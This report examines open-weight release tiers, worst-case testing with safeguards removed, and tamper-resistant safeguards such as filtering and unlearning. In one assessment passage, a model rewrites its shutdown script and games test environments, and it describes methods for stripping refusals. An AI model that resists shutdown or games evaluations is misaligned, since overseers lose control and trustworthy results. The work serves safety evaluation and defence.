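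DeepSeek promises a model card with each release of a general-purpose model, stating which risk areas it assessed and summarising the results and its reasons for publishing. The cards will help outsiders understand decisions to release models, but will reveal less about decisions to hold them back, which would show most clearly where DeepSeek draws the line between the two. If a model fails, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

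The L3 rule resembles a recommendation in *Beyond the Binary*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of release in which rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety determine how open a model can be. DeepSeek asks for that kind of demonstration only at the top. At L1, it is enough that a stronger model is already available to download.

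The policy's status is uncertain. By 4 December, the day after publication, the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website, according to 观察者网, which relied on copies that readers had saved. The document may have disappeared because of a correction, a change of mind or a technical fault.

### Does the tier measure capability or risk?

Accounts of the policy differ on what DeepSeek compares. Yicai Global describes an L1 model as less capable than the strongest open-weight model, 观察者网 describes it as scoring lower on benchmarks, and 程 describes it as posing lower risk. These criteria give the same result for many models, but not all.

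DeepSeek evaluates whether a model has an ability, whether it tends to use it, and whether the available safeguards bring the risk down to an acceptable level. 刘 gives the example of deception, where a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so differs from one that has that tendency. If a new model matches the strongest open-weight model at deception but almost never deceives anyone in tests, a comparison of capability puts it in L2, but a comparison of risk might put it in L1.

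Capability is a safer basis than tendencies for deciding how much scrutiny an open-weight model gets, because anyone with the weights can retrain its tendencies, usually with far less effort than teaching it a new skill would take. Tendencies still matter for accidents, since most people who download a model will not retrain it to behave badly. DeepSeek could consider them in the later analysis without letting good behaviour lower the tier.

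### Where GLM-5.3 would fall

The tier assigned to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 depends heavily on the choice of test. DeepSeek's policy did not bind Z.ai and came out after the model, but Z.ai published cybersecurity scores that can be used in DeepSeek's comparison.

GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. Two leading closed models scored 83.8 and 83.6, so GLM-5.3 was at the closed frontier, which suggests L3. It scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, which measures how well models can exploit vulnerabilities. That score was far above the 32.2 of Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model, but far below the 78.0 of the leading closed model, which suggests L2.

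At L2, the developer could publish the weights after meeting the five conditions, but at L3 it would have to keep them private unless it could document a safety margin.

Neither result is clearly right. GLM-5.3 leads on CyberGym by less than one point. The test has about 1,500 tasks, and chance can move a score near 84% by roughly a percentage point, so the three models are effectively tied. DeepSeek's rule assigns L3 to a model that ties with the frontier, which is sensible if the models are equally capable. But when several strong models score close together near the top of a test, the test may no longer distinguish between them. The gap of almost 24 points on ExploitBench is too large to dismiss as chance.

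One way to choose is to apply the bottleneck idea from Tse and colleagues. If attackers have plenty of known vulnerabilities but struggle to turn them into working attacks, ExploitBench deserves more weight and GLM-5.3 belongs in L2. GLM-5.3 also ranks behind the leading closed models on Epoch AI's broader cybersecurity index, which supports placing it there.

A more cautious developer would take the highest tier that any credible test indicates. This avoids explaining away an inconvenient result, but one nearly saturated test could then keep a model in L3 indefinitely. Whichever rule it uses, a developer should name the tests and say how it will combine them before it sees the scores. Otherwise, staff who want to publish the weights can use the room left by expert judgement to argue for the test that indicates a lower tier.

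Safeguards also make open and closed models difficult to compare. A closed model may refuse offensive hacking tasks, which lowers its score and makes the open-weight model look closer to the frontier than it is. Government testers such as AISI can arrange to have the safeguards switched off, but a rival company usually can't. It would have to use scores from the closed model's developer or an independent tester and hope that they ran the test in a similar way.

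Most releases will be easier to assign to a tier. Amazon's Ergo, which trails the best Chinese open-weight model in general ability, would probably be L1 in most areas under DeepSeek's rules, although a model with a low general score could still score high in one area.

### What marginal risk adds

DeepSeek's tiers are a simple way to estimate how much risk a release adds beyond existing models and tools. If a better hacking model has been available for months, releasing a weaker one gives attackers little they don't already have. Likewise, a high score on dangerous chemistry questions overstates the risk a release adds if people can find the same answers with an ordinary search engine.

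A proper estimate of the risk a release adds compares what would happen with the release and without it. Tse and colleagues recommend testing a model against both existing tools and proprietary models, though they note that most evaluations still don't do so systematically. They also want developers to repeat the affected tests after any important change to the training data, the model's tools or the form of release. A model that adds little risk as a chatbot may add much more once it can run programs and keep working for hours.

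Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework sets precautions according to how a model compares with the closed frontier. Open-weight models beyond the frontier need the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit, and continuous monitoring afterwards. Models level with it need standardised evaluations and shared safety guidance, and those well below it need only light measures. DeepSeek is stricter with models that match the frontier, since it will not publish them without a documented margin. Concordia AI and Z.ai do not specify precautions for models slightly behind the frontier, where most of DeepSeek's L2 models would fall.

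The two reference groups provide different evidence about marginal risk because attackers can already use a strong open-weight model without any deployment controls, whereas a strong closed model is available only through a service that may block them. When OpenAI released Astra behind additional safeguards in September, it advanced the closed frontier in hacking without giving everyone an unrestricted model of that ability. An open-weight model that had been level with the frontier could drop from L3 to L2 as a result, even though publishing it would make the same ability available to the same people as before.

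One argument for letting the tier fall anyway is that defenders can use the better closed model to prepare, as AISI suggests, so an open-weight model may do less damage six months later. That depends on defenders having access to the closed model and using the time well. It is also more plausible for software, which a company can patch, than for biological threats, where a new vaccine or screening system takes much longer. A developer should have to show that defences have improved, instead of treating a new closed model as proof.

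### How small steps add up

Because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, a series of small increases in risk can pass a test that one large increase would fail. Suppose a developer considers a release safe if it raises an amateur's chance of carrying out some attack by no more than two percentage points over the best model already available. Ten successive releases could each pass this test and together raise that chance from 5% to 25%.

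DeepSeek's scheme partly guards against this. A model that raises the highest level of capability available for download is at least L2 and needs a red-line analysis. But DeepSeek applies the analysis only to its own models. Once a less careful company publishes a more dangerous model, a slightly weaker one from DeepSeek qualifies as L1, because L1 covers models weaker than one already public.

One remedy is to review the cumulative risk of releases as well as the risk each one adds. Tse and colleagues advise developers to check periodically whether the overall trend in capability has changed what the release threshold should be. According to 程, DeepSeek estimates both the cumulative and the marginal contribution of each model to risk. Recording cumulative risk restrains developers only if some level of it stops the next release. A developer could set that level by comparing each new model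 with both the latest competitor and a fixed baseline, such as the open-weight models available at the start of 2026.

The timing of such a review matters because its findings cannot be applied to models people have already downloaded. If a review in 2027 concludes that ten releases have together gone too far, the developer can only refuse to publish the eleventh, which may itself be a small step. The limit has to be low enough to take effect before releases go too far.

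Absolute red lines protect more firmly because they do not change when a competitor publishes a better model. A model that could give decisive help to a biological attack crosses the line even if many others could do the same. DeepSeek applies red-line analysis at L2 and L3 but does not list it as a condition for L1. That leaves a gap if the strongest open-weight model has crossed a red line, since a slightly weaker model may have crossed it too. DeepSeek's general refusal to release models with unacceptable risk should cover such a model, but an ordinary assessment may be less likely to detect the problem.

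One argument against red lines is that withholding a model protects no one if an equivalent model is already available. Attackers will use the older model, while researchers and companies lose a useful product. This objection is strong when the two models really are interchangeable, and a red line that ignores it can block useful work while adding very little safety.

Models with the same score are often not interchangeable, however. One may run on a single computer while another needs a rack of expensive chips, or one may be much easier to fine-tune. One may also be cheaper to run, as DeepSeek V4-Pro was by a wide margin over GLM-5.2 in AISI's simulated attacks. A cheaper model can add considerable risk even if it is no more capable. A second dangerous model also makes containment harder, because model hubs and inference hosts that agreed to drop the first would now have to drop both.

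The same argument also weakens the case for publishing. If an equivalent model is already available to download, defenders as well as attackers can use it, so the new release adds little to defenders' protection. A developer that counts only the marginal risk of its model should also count only the marginal benefit. That benefit may still favour publication, through lower prices, better support for a neglected language or a more permissive licence.

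## How can a model be tested as if its safeguards had been removed?

Tier schemes compare models by their test scores, but a model tested as released can score far below what a downloader can get out of it. OpenAI found an extreme case in 2025 while preparing gpt-oss-120b for publication. On long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the version meant for the public scored zero because it refused to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that a copy OpenAI had trained to stop refusing and to do better at biology beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%.

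Testing the released version therefore gives only a lower bound on what a downloader can do with the model, because retraining it may produce much better results. Tse and colleagues treat worst-case fine-tuning as a necessary step in testing open weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agrees, but cautions that it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

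Testing a model "without safeguards" can mean switching off the filters on a hosted service, removing the refusals trained into the weights, or going further and training the model in a dangerous field. The filters don't apply to anyone who downloads the weights, and the further training adds ability as well as uncovering it. The guardrail-free testing in DeepSeek's new policy removes only the external filters, according to ChinaTechNews. A model could pass such a test because of refusals that somebody later removes. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

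### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers used the training system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They made one copy that almost never refused, with little loss of general ability, and trained others specifically in biology and hacking.

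The researchers compared the copy of gpt-oss retrained for biology with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold, and with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on the other in-house tests. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data for that skill. In four more tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

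Hacking ability hardly changed. The released model had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals could not raise its score. Training on 264 hacking puzzles raised its score on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's. None of the models completed the simulated network tests without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as mishandling time limits or giving up too soon on a promising approach, which extra hacking practice did little to fix.

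The researchers also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker can make that many attempts when searching open-source code in private, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

These results informed the release. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained copies did not reach High in either field. On most biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level, so OpenAI judged that publication would add little to what people could already download.

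OpenAI compared its retrained copy of gpt-oss with other open models that it had not retrained. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, which is a sensible way to err when deciding whether to publish a model. But nobody learned how dangerous the other models were in the worst case, and the baseline left for later developers was probably too low.

### Measuring the safety gap

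Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, turned this kind of before-and-after test into software that any developer can use. They define the safety gap as the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Effective dangerous capability means the ability to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests. Measuring it directly would take a set of dangerous questions with expert answers, which would itself be risky to publish, so the researchers use a rough substitute:

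effective dangerous capability ≈ accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the model's score on mostly harmless multiple-choice questions about related biology, chemistry and hacking. The compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing.

Suppose a model answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. Removing its safeguards lowers its accuracy to 68% and raises its compliance to 95%, so its effective dangerous capability becomes 0.68 × 0.95 = 0.646. The safety gap, the difference between the two figures, is 0.611. A smaller model with the same compliance rates and 40% accuracy before and after would go from 0.02 to 0.38, a gap of 0.36.

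Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap between models with and without safeguards widened with size in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, across models from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. This may be because refusals hide whatever a model knows, and larger models generally know more.

The measure is crude. A model that guessed at random would still get about 25% of four-option questions right, so with 95% compliance it would score 0.24. Choosing the right option is also much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work.

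A tier should depend on the stripped model's score, because a small gap between that score and the original model's doesn't show that the model is safe. A model that never refuses has no gap, yet it is just as dangerous as its stripped version. The gap is more useful for working out how far a good safety record depends on refusals that a downloader can remove.

### What developers and outside testers have done since

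In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in the public disclosures of Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek that they had tested their open models with the safeguards removed. Practice has since improved, though unevenly.

The American company Thinking Machines Lab tested its Inkling models in several ways before publishing their weights in 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, early access for four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to draw out the models' worst-case capabilities. One of the four, FAR.AI, tried to elicit dangerous chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking abilities. Another, Apollo Research, looked for scheming and sabotage.

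The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, could make harmful abilities easier to use, because it did not treat a score below the frontier as sufficient. Since the conclusion is about marginal risk, it also depends on how dangerous the existing models become when someone fine-tunes them.

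Chinese developers have also begun to use outside testers. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to assess the August version of V4 Pro, agreeing the fee in advance and giving up any right to review or block the findings.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In its tests, the model rewrote its shutdown script in 12% of relevant cases with the service's guardrails on and 40% with them off. When testers adapted their prompts to get around the model's safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area. The service's guardrails, which people who download the model don't get, improved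 its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

Even the 40% figure is not a worst case, because Concordia AI only prompted the model and did not retrain it. The filters were off, but the model's safety training was still in place. This setup is a good approximation of what careless users will run but a poor guide to what a hostile team could build, particularly for shutdown resistance, a tendency that further training could strengthen or weaken.

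Concordia AI also found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight models in all five areas. That would put the model in L1 under DeepSeek's own scheme, published a week later. The models could rank differently after fine-tuning, because some gain more from it than others.

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, after Moonshot AI had launched it as a service but before the company published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2 and with leading closed models whose safeguards the testers had disabled.

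| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: tasks ending in full control of the target program | Not reported | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated corporate network: average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Same network: complete attacks | Not reported | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work, so its safety gap in hacking (the difference that removing its refusals would make) was probably close to zero. The scores are still a lower bound on its hacking ability, because the institutes did not train the model further in hacking before testing it.

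The single complete attack matters more than the averages suggest, because it showed that a model about to become downloadable could take over a small, poorly defended network by itself once someone had given it access. In OpenAI's study a year earlier, no model got through even the easier simulated networks without hints. Kimi K3's success rate is much less certain, since one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

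### Which attacker should the test represent?

A worst-case test always assumes something about the attacker, and developers often leave that assumption vague. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would fix the description before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. This would make it harder to dismiss an alarming result afterwards on the grounds that the assumed attacker was unrealistic.

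The attributes need separate descriptions because an attacker may have some and lack others. OpenAI's simulated attacker had money and machine-learning skill, and the researchers gave it biological training data that a novice probably could not have assembled. The High threshold for biology concerns help for novices, so the study gives something like an upper limit on the help a novice could get from a copy prepared by experts. A trained biologist who lacks one laboratory technique needs a different test, which would measure help with that technique alone.

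A developer could pair the four kinds of user that Tse and colleagues distinguish with tests as follows:

| User | What they can do with the weights | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Run the original, or a copy that someone else has stripped | Service filters off, then refusals removed |
| Skilled developer | Remove refusals and attach common tools | Refusals removed, with tools and long running times |
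| Professional team | Train the model in one field | Fine-tuning in each risk area on a modest budget |
| Well-resourced group | Retrain it with specialist data and a large computing budget | Fine-tuning on a budget like that of the gpt-oss study |

The test of what an ordinary user could do includes a model with its safeguards removed, because other people share such copies. Versions specialised for one attack are less likely to spread, since a group that has spent a million dollars preparing one has good reason to keep it private.

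Open weights probably make the most difference to people who can adapt a strong model but could never afford to build one. A wealthy state may already have its own experts and models, in which case a new release adds little to what it can do. A developer that simulates only a state or only a lone amateur would learn very little about the people in between.

### How a worst-case test can still fall short

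Even a well-funded test may miss abilities that others later bring out. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai had rewarded the model for finding security flaws but had not set out to double its score for exploiting them.

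In OpenAI's study, by contrast, further training in hacking had achieved almost nothing. Z.ai started from a different model and used many more practice environments, some built by AI agents. An outsider might not have been able to match that work at the time, but it will become easier as training tools improve, so a worst-case estimate needs to specify a date as well as a budget.

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated gpt-oss. Their training data was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They gave the model basic tools, although other researchers had got better results by splitting a task among several agents. They also did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

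A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Concordia AI saw frequent signs of this in its shutdown tests and warned readers to interpret the results carefully. The true rate of shutdown resistance could be higher than 40% if the model behaved better because it recognised the test, or lower if it was acting out what it took to be an artificial scenario. Removing refusals does not solve this problem, since a model without them can still recognise a test.

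Other errors make models look more capable than they are. Concordia AI noticed that V4 Pro sometimes searched for answers or exploited weaknesses in the testing environment. OpenAI tried to prevent such searches by blocking websites that contained solutions to its hacking puzzles. Without such precautions, a tester may mistake a model's search skill for hacking skill and put the model in too high a tier.

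Cost limits what smaller developers can do. A million-dollar computing budget is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, but large for a university or start-up. Removing refusals is much cheaper, though it still takes suitable hardware. In 2025, the Safety Gap Toolkit could do this on a single server with eight high-end chips for models of up to about 300 billion parameters, less than half the 753 billion in GLM-5.3. The developer also has to secure the modified copies, because they are more dangerous than the model it intends to publish.

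David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A negative result is still useful evidence. If skilled people with a large budget fail to make a model dangerous, a weaker attacker is less likely to succeed. The result is much weaker evidence if the testers only switched off a filter, so a developer should publish what its testers tried along with their scores.

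### Lighter tests for weaker models

Running the full gpt-oss procedure on every open-weight model would waste money and discourage useful releases. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) considers how much testing European regulators can justifiably demand. Under EU law, a required test must be suitable for assessing the risk and necessary, meaning that no less burdensome test works as well. Its burden also must not clearly outweigh its benefit.

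One proposed approach is to start with cheap tests and move to expensive ones only if the results leave doubt or suggest a higher risk. For example, to test whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software, a tester could start with HonestCyberEval, which shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, so the tester can stop. Success is much weaker evidence, because real attackers do not know where to look. The tester would then move on to BountyBench, which is closer to professional security work, or to CyberGym, which has more tasks and costs more to run.

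This staged approach suits open-weight models if even the first test uses a version that does not refuse. A failure is evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the model attempted the task. If refusals are left in place, a capable model could be excused from further testing after the first step, as gpt-oss would have been on the biology questions where it scored zero.

Developers should also make the decision separately for each kind of risk, because a model that trails the frontier overall may still be highly capable in one area. CAISI (2026) estimated in April that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier overall, but Concordia AI found that the August version exceeded human baselines on some biology tests and could help with laboratory troubleshooting. A developer in that position could reasonably do less worst-case testing for hacking and more for biology.

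When judging the burden, Mougan and colleagues would consider a company's size and capacity, how it plans to release the model, and how far its constraints result from its own choices. The last consideration matters for open weights. A developer's small budget does not make its model safer to download, and a start-up that cannot afford a worst-case test before its launch date can launch a hosted service first or ask an outside institute for help.

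### What a tier could specify

An intermediate tier could specify how much computing, staff time and expertise testers must have when they simulate an attacker. At a minimum, they might remove the model's refusals and then fine-tune it in any risk area where it matches or exceeds the best downloadable model. A budget of a million dollars or more would make sense for models nearly as capable as the best closed ones. Regulators or developers would have to review these amounts regularly, since the same money buys more capability each year.

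The developer would name the tests in advance. They should include tasks that the best models still fail, and some private tasks that could not have leaked into the training data. At least one competing open-weight model should go through the same retraining, which would correct the imbalance in OpenAI's comparison. The competing developer would not need to cooperate, because its model's weights are already public.

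Outside testers need more access than an ordinary customer gets. Neither the V4 Pro nor the Kimi K3 assessment included fine-tuning, so they couldn't measure how much it would raise the scores. A developer could let testers fine-tune the model on the developer's own servers, which would keep the weights private until publication. Testers also need enough time for their findings to influence the release decision. AISI and CAISI published their preliminary findings on Kimi K3 only four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for releasing the weights.

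Finally, the tier could specify when a test result is no longer valid. Before publication, any change to the model's weights or tools should trigger the repeat tests that Tse and colleagues recommend. OpenAI tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, which is reasonable if a few checks confirm that the final version performs similarly. After publication, a retest would make sense when someone's fine-tuned version clearly exceeds the developer's worst-case estimate. The developer could not recall any copies, but it could warn the companies hosting the model and correct its estimates before the next release. If Z.ai had published a worst-case ExploitBench estimate for GLM-5.2, it could have been checked immediately against GLM-5.3's score of 54.4.

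## Can safeguards built into the weights survive modification?

A worst-case test measures how much of a model's safety remains after someone tries to remove it. For most open-weight models very little remains, because their main weight-level safeguard is refusal training. Researchers have developed several alternatives that are harder to undo. They usually measure tamper resistance by how much fine-tuning an attacker needs to undo the safeguard, counted in tokens of training text or in steps. Each step adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples.

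### Why refusal training is shallow

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, from the text its developer has collected, whatever the subject. Refusal training comes later and uses far fewer examples. It changes whether the model answers certain requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them stays in the weights. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude that once a model has a capability, removing it is extremely hard.

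Someone who wants to undo the refusals therefore doesn't need to teach the model any biology or chemistry, only to change how it responds, which takes little data and computing power. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety fine-tuning and similar methods have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. The copy of gpt-oss that OpenAI trained to stop refusing kept nearly all of its general ability, which fits this explanation.

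An intermediate tier that asks only for refusal training therefore does almost nothing about a determined downloader.

### Training against simulated tampering

One response is to train the model against simulated attacks. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They started with Meta's 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and gave it an ordinary safeguard that made it perform badly on dangerous subjects. The training program then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps, measured how much dangerous ability came back, and adjusted the pre-attack weights so that a similar attack would recover less. It repeated this cycle 750 times.

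Each adjustment reduces a combined penalty:

penalty = λ₁ × (dangerous ability after the simulated attack) + λ₂ × (damage to ordinary abilities)

The second term is necessary because a developer could make any model tamper-resistant by overwriting its weights with random numbers, which would also make it useless. For biology and hacking, the researchers set λ₁ to 4 and λ₂ to 1. How they measured the first term also mattered. When they rewarded the model for making the attacker's training go badly, it learned to disrupt only the first few steps, and the attacker soon recovered. Rewarding it for staying uncertain about dangerous text worked throughout the simulated attack.

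The researchers tested the result on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge that is close to weapons work but not hazardous in itself. Guessing gives a score of 25%. They compared TAR with RMU, a common method for removing knowledge from a finished model.

| Area | Original model | RMU, before and after attacks | TAR, before and after attacks | General knowledge, original and TAR |
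|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Hacking | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The scores after attack are averages over as many as 26 kinds of fine-tuning, typically 500 steps long. RMU lost most of its effect, while TAR kept the model near chance in chemistry and hacking and well below its original score in biology. But TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 percentage points, which few commercial developers would accept. TAR did much less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers from the TAR model succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the original model.

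Later evaluations of TAR were less favourable. Qi and colleagues retested it under other conditions in December 2024, as did Che and colleagues in 2025. According to O'Brien and colleagues, both groups found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and that the protected models wrote less fluently and lost unrelated abilities. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav found that defences built against fine-tuning also failed against attacks simpler than fine-tuning.

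*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) explores simulating larger attacks during training. This may help, but the developer still has to guess what attackers will try, and attackers can study the finished model for as long as they like before choosing a method.

### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning methods try to erase the knowledge itself. RMU, for example, retrains a finished model to move its internal representation of dangerous text towards random values while keeping its representation of other text roughly the same. The model then does little better than guessing on questions about pathogens.

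Knowledge that training was meant to remove often comes back quickly, probably because most of it was still in the model. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that training a finished model rarely changes its stored knowledge deeply. They cite 2023 work by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over existing abilities. An attacker who removes the wrapper recovers those abilities without teaching them to the model again.

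The speed of recovery supports this explanation. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from small models and then fine-tuned each one on biology until it predicted biological text as well as an unrestricted model. This took 13 million tokens after RMU, compared with 85 million after training on data without biology articles. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered data and found that it raised the fine-tuning needed to recover medical knowledge only from 0.10 million to 0.15 million tokens. The model's errors on medical text started much higher than with filtering alone but fell steeply as soon as fine-tuning began.

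Safeguards do not seem to survive better in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that RMU lost resistance faster than filtering as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size they tried, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo their best filtering method as to undo RMU.

Users can also undo unlearning by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, and found that it rapidly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on general Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. A company that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents could unknowingly remove the safeguard and then pass on the weakened version.

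### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A more durable approach is to keep dangerous text out of the pre-training data, so the model never learns from it. O'Brien and colleagues ran what is still the main test of this idea for open weights, training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each.

Their filter works in two stages. A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which the researchers drew up from about 24,000 documents related to biological threats. Most documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the training data. A small language model then checks the rest and selects which to discard. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every document with two or more blocklist terms, between 8% and 10% of the total.

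The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over about 10,000 steps. The models remained substantially resistant throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which had undone circuit breaking, did not change the filtered models' scores on biological threats.

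Whether this is enough depends on what limits the attacker. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which a small business or a student could afford to rent. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing power. The WMDP questions and accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to create, and they are only a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapon instructions, which would need rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how the quality of such data affects the speed of relearning, so this part of the case for filtering rests on judgement.

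Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract that answered each one. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason about biology that was missing from their training data. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

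O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could read it without a model's help. This argument is good when one abstract contains everything the person needs, but weaker for current models that can search the web, collect dozens of papers and work out how they fit together, because a novice might be unable to do the same. A developer that relies on filtering should therefore test the model with search tools attached.

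Filtering training data seems to work much better against some harms than others. A model needs exact facts to help with a pathogen, and those facts appear in a small share of documents. It needs no special facts to use toxic language or to be willing to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues found that models filtered for toxic and harmful content did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Filtering may have the same limitation for manipulation, which draws on an ordinary understanding of people and language.

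The researchers mixed deliberately incorrect biology documents into the last part of training and found no convincing benefit over filtering out the facts alone. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on tests about biological threats, perhaps by making the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### What happens at larger scale

These experiments used small models. GLM-5.3 is more than 100 times the size of the *Deep Ignorance* models, which had no chat training and were not competitive even with other models their size. Results from small models can still help if they show a trend.

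Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field. They removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. If a news article about the war in Syria contains a few sentences about a disease spread by sand flies, a token filter can remove just those sentences, while a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article.

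At the largest size, token filtering left the model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model also refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. This answers a common worry that a model can't recognise a dangerous subject it wasn't trained on.

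The trend in tamper resistance was less encouraging. As models grew, the computing power needed to restore medical knowledge through fine-tuning fell as a share of that used in pre-training. Glarou and Jaggi found that, with document filtering alone, the absolute number of tokens needed for recovery also fell, from 0.13 million at 113 million parameters to 0.10 million at about a billion. A large filtered model has much less knowledge of the subject than a large unfiltered one, but fine-tuning may restore that knowledge quickly.

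Glarou and Jaggi tried to make medical performance slower to restore by adding active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. In a model with about a billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens to restore medical performance, roughly 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold in the smallest model, so it grew with size. Performance on general text hardly changed, but performance on biology, the nearest field to medicine, fell somewhat more than with filtering alone.

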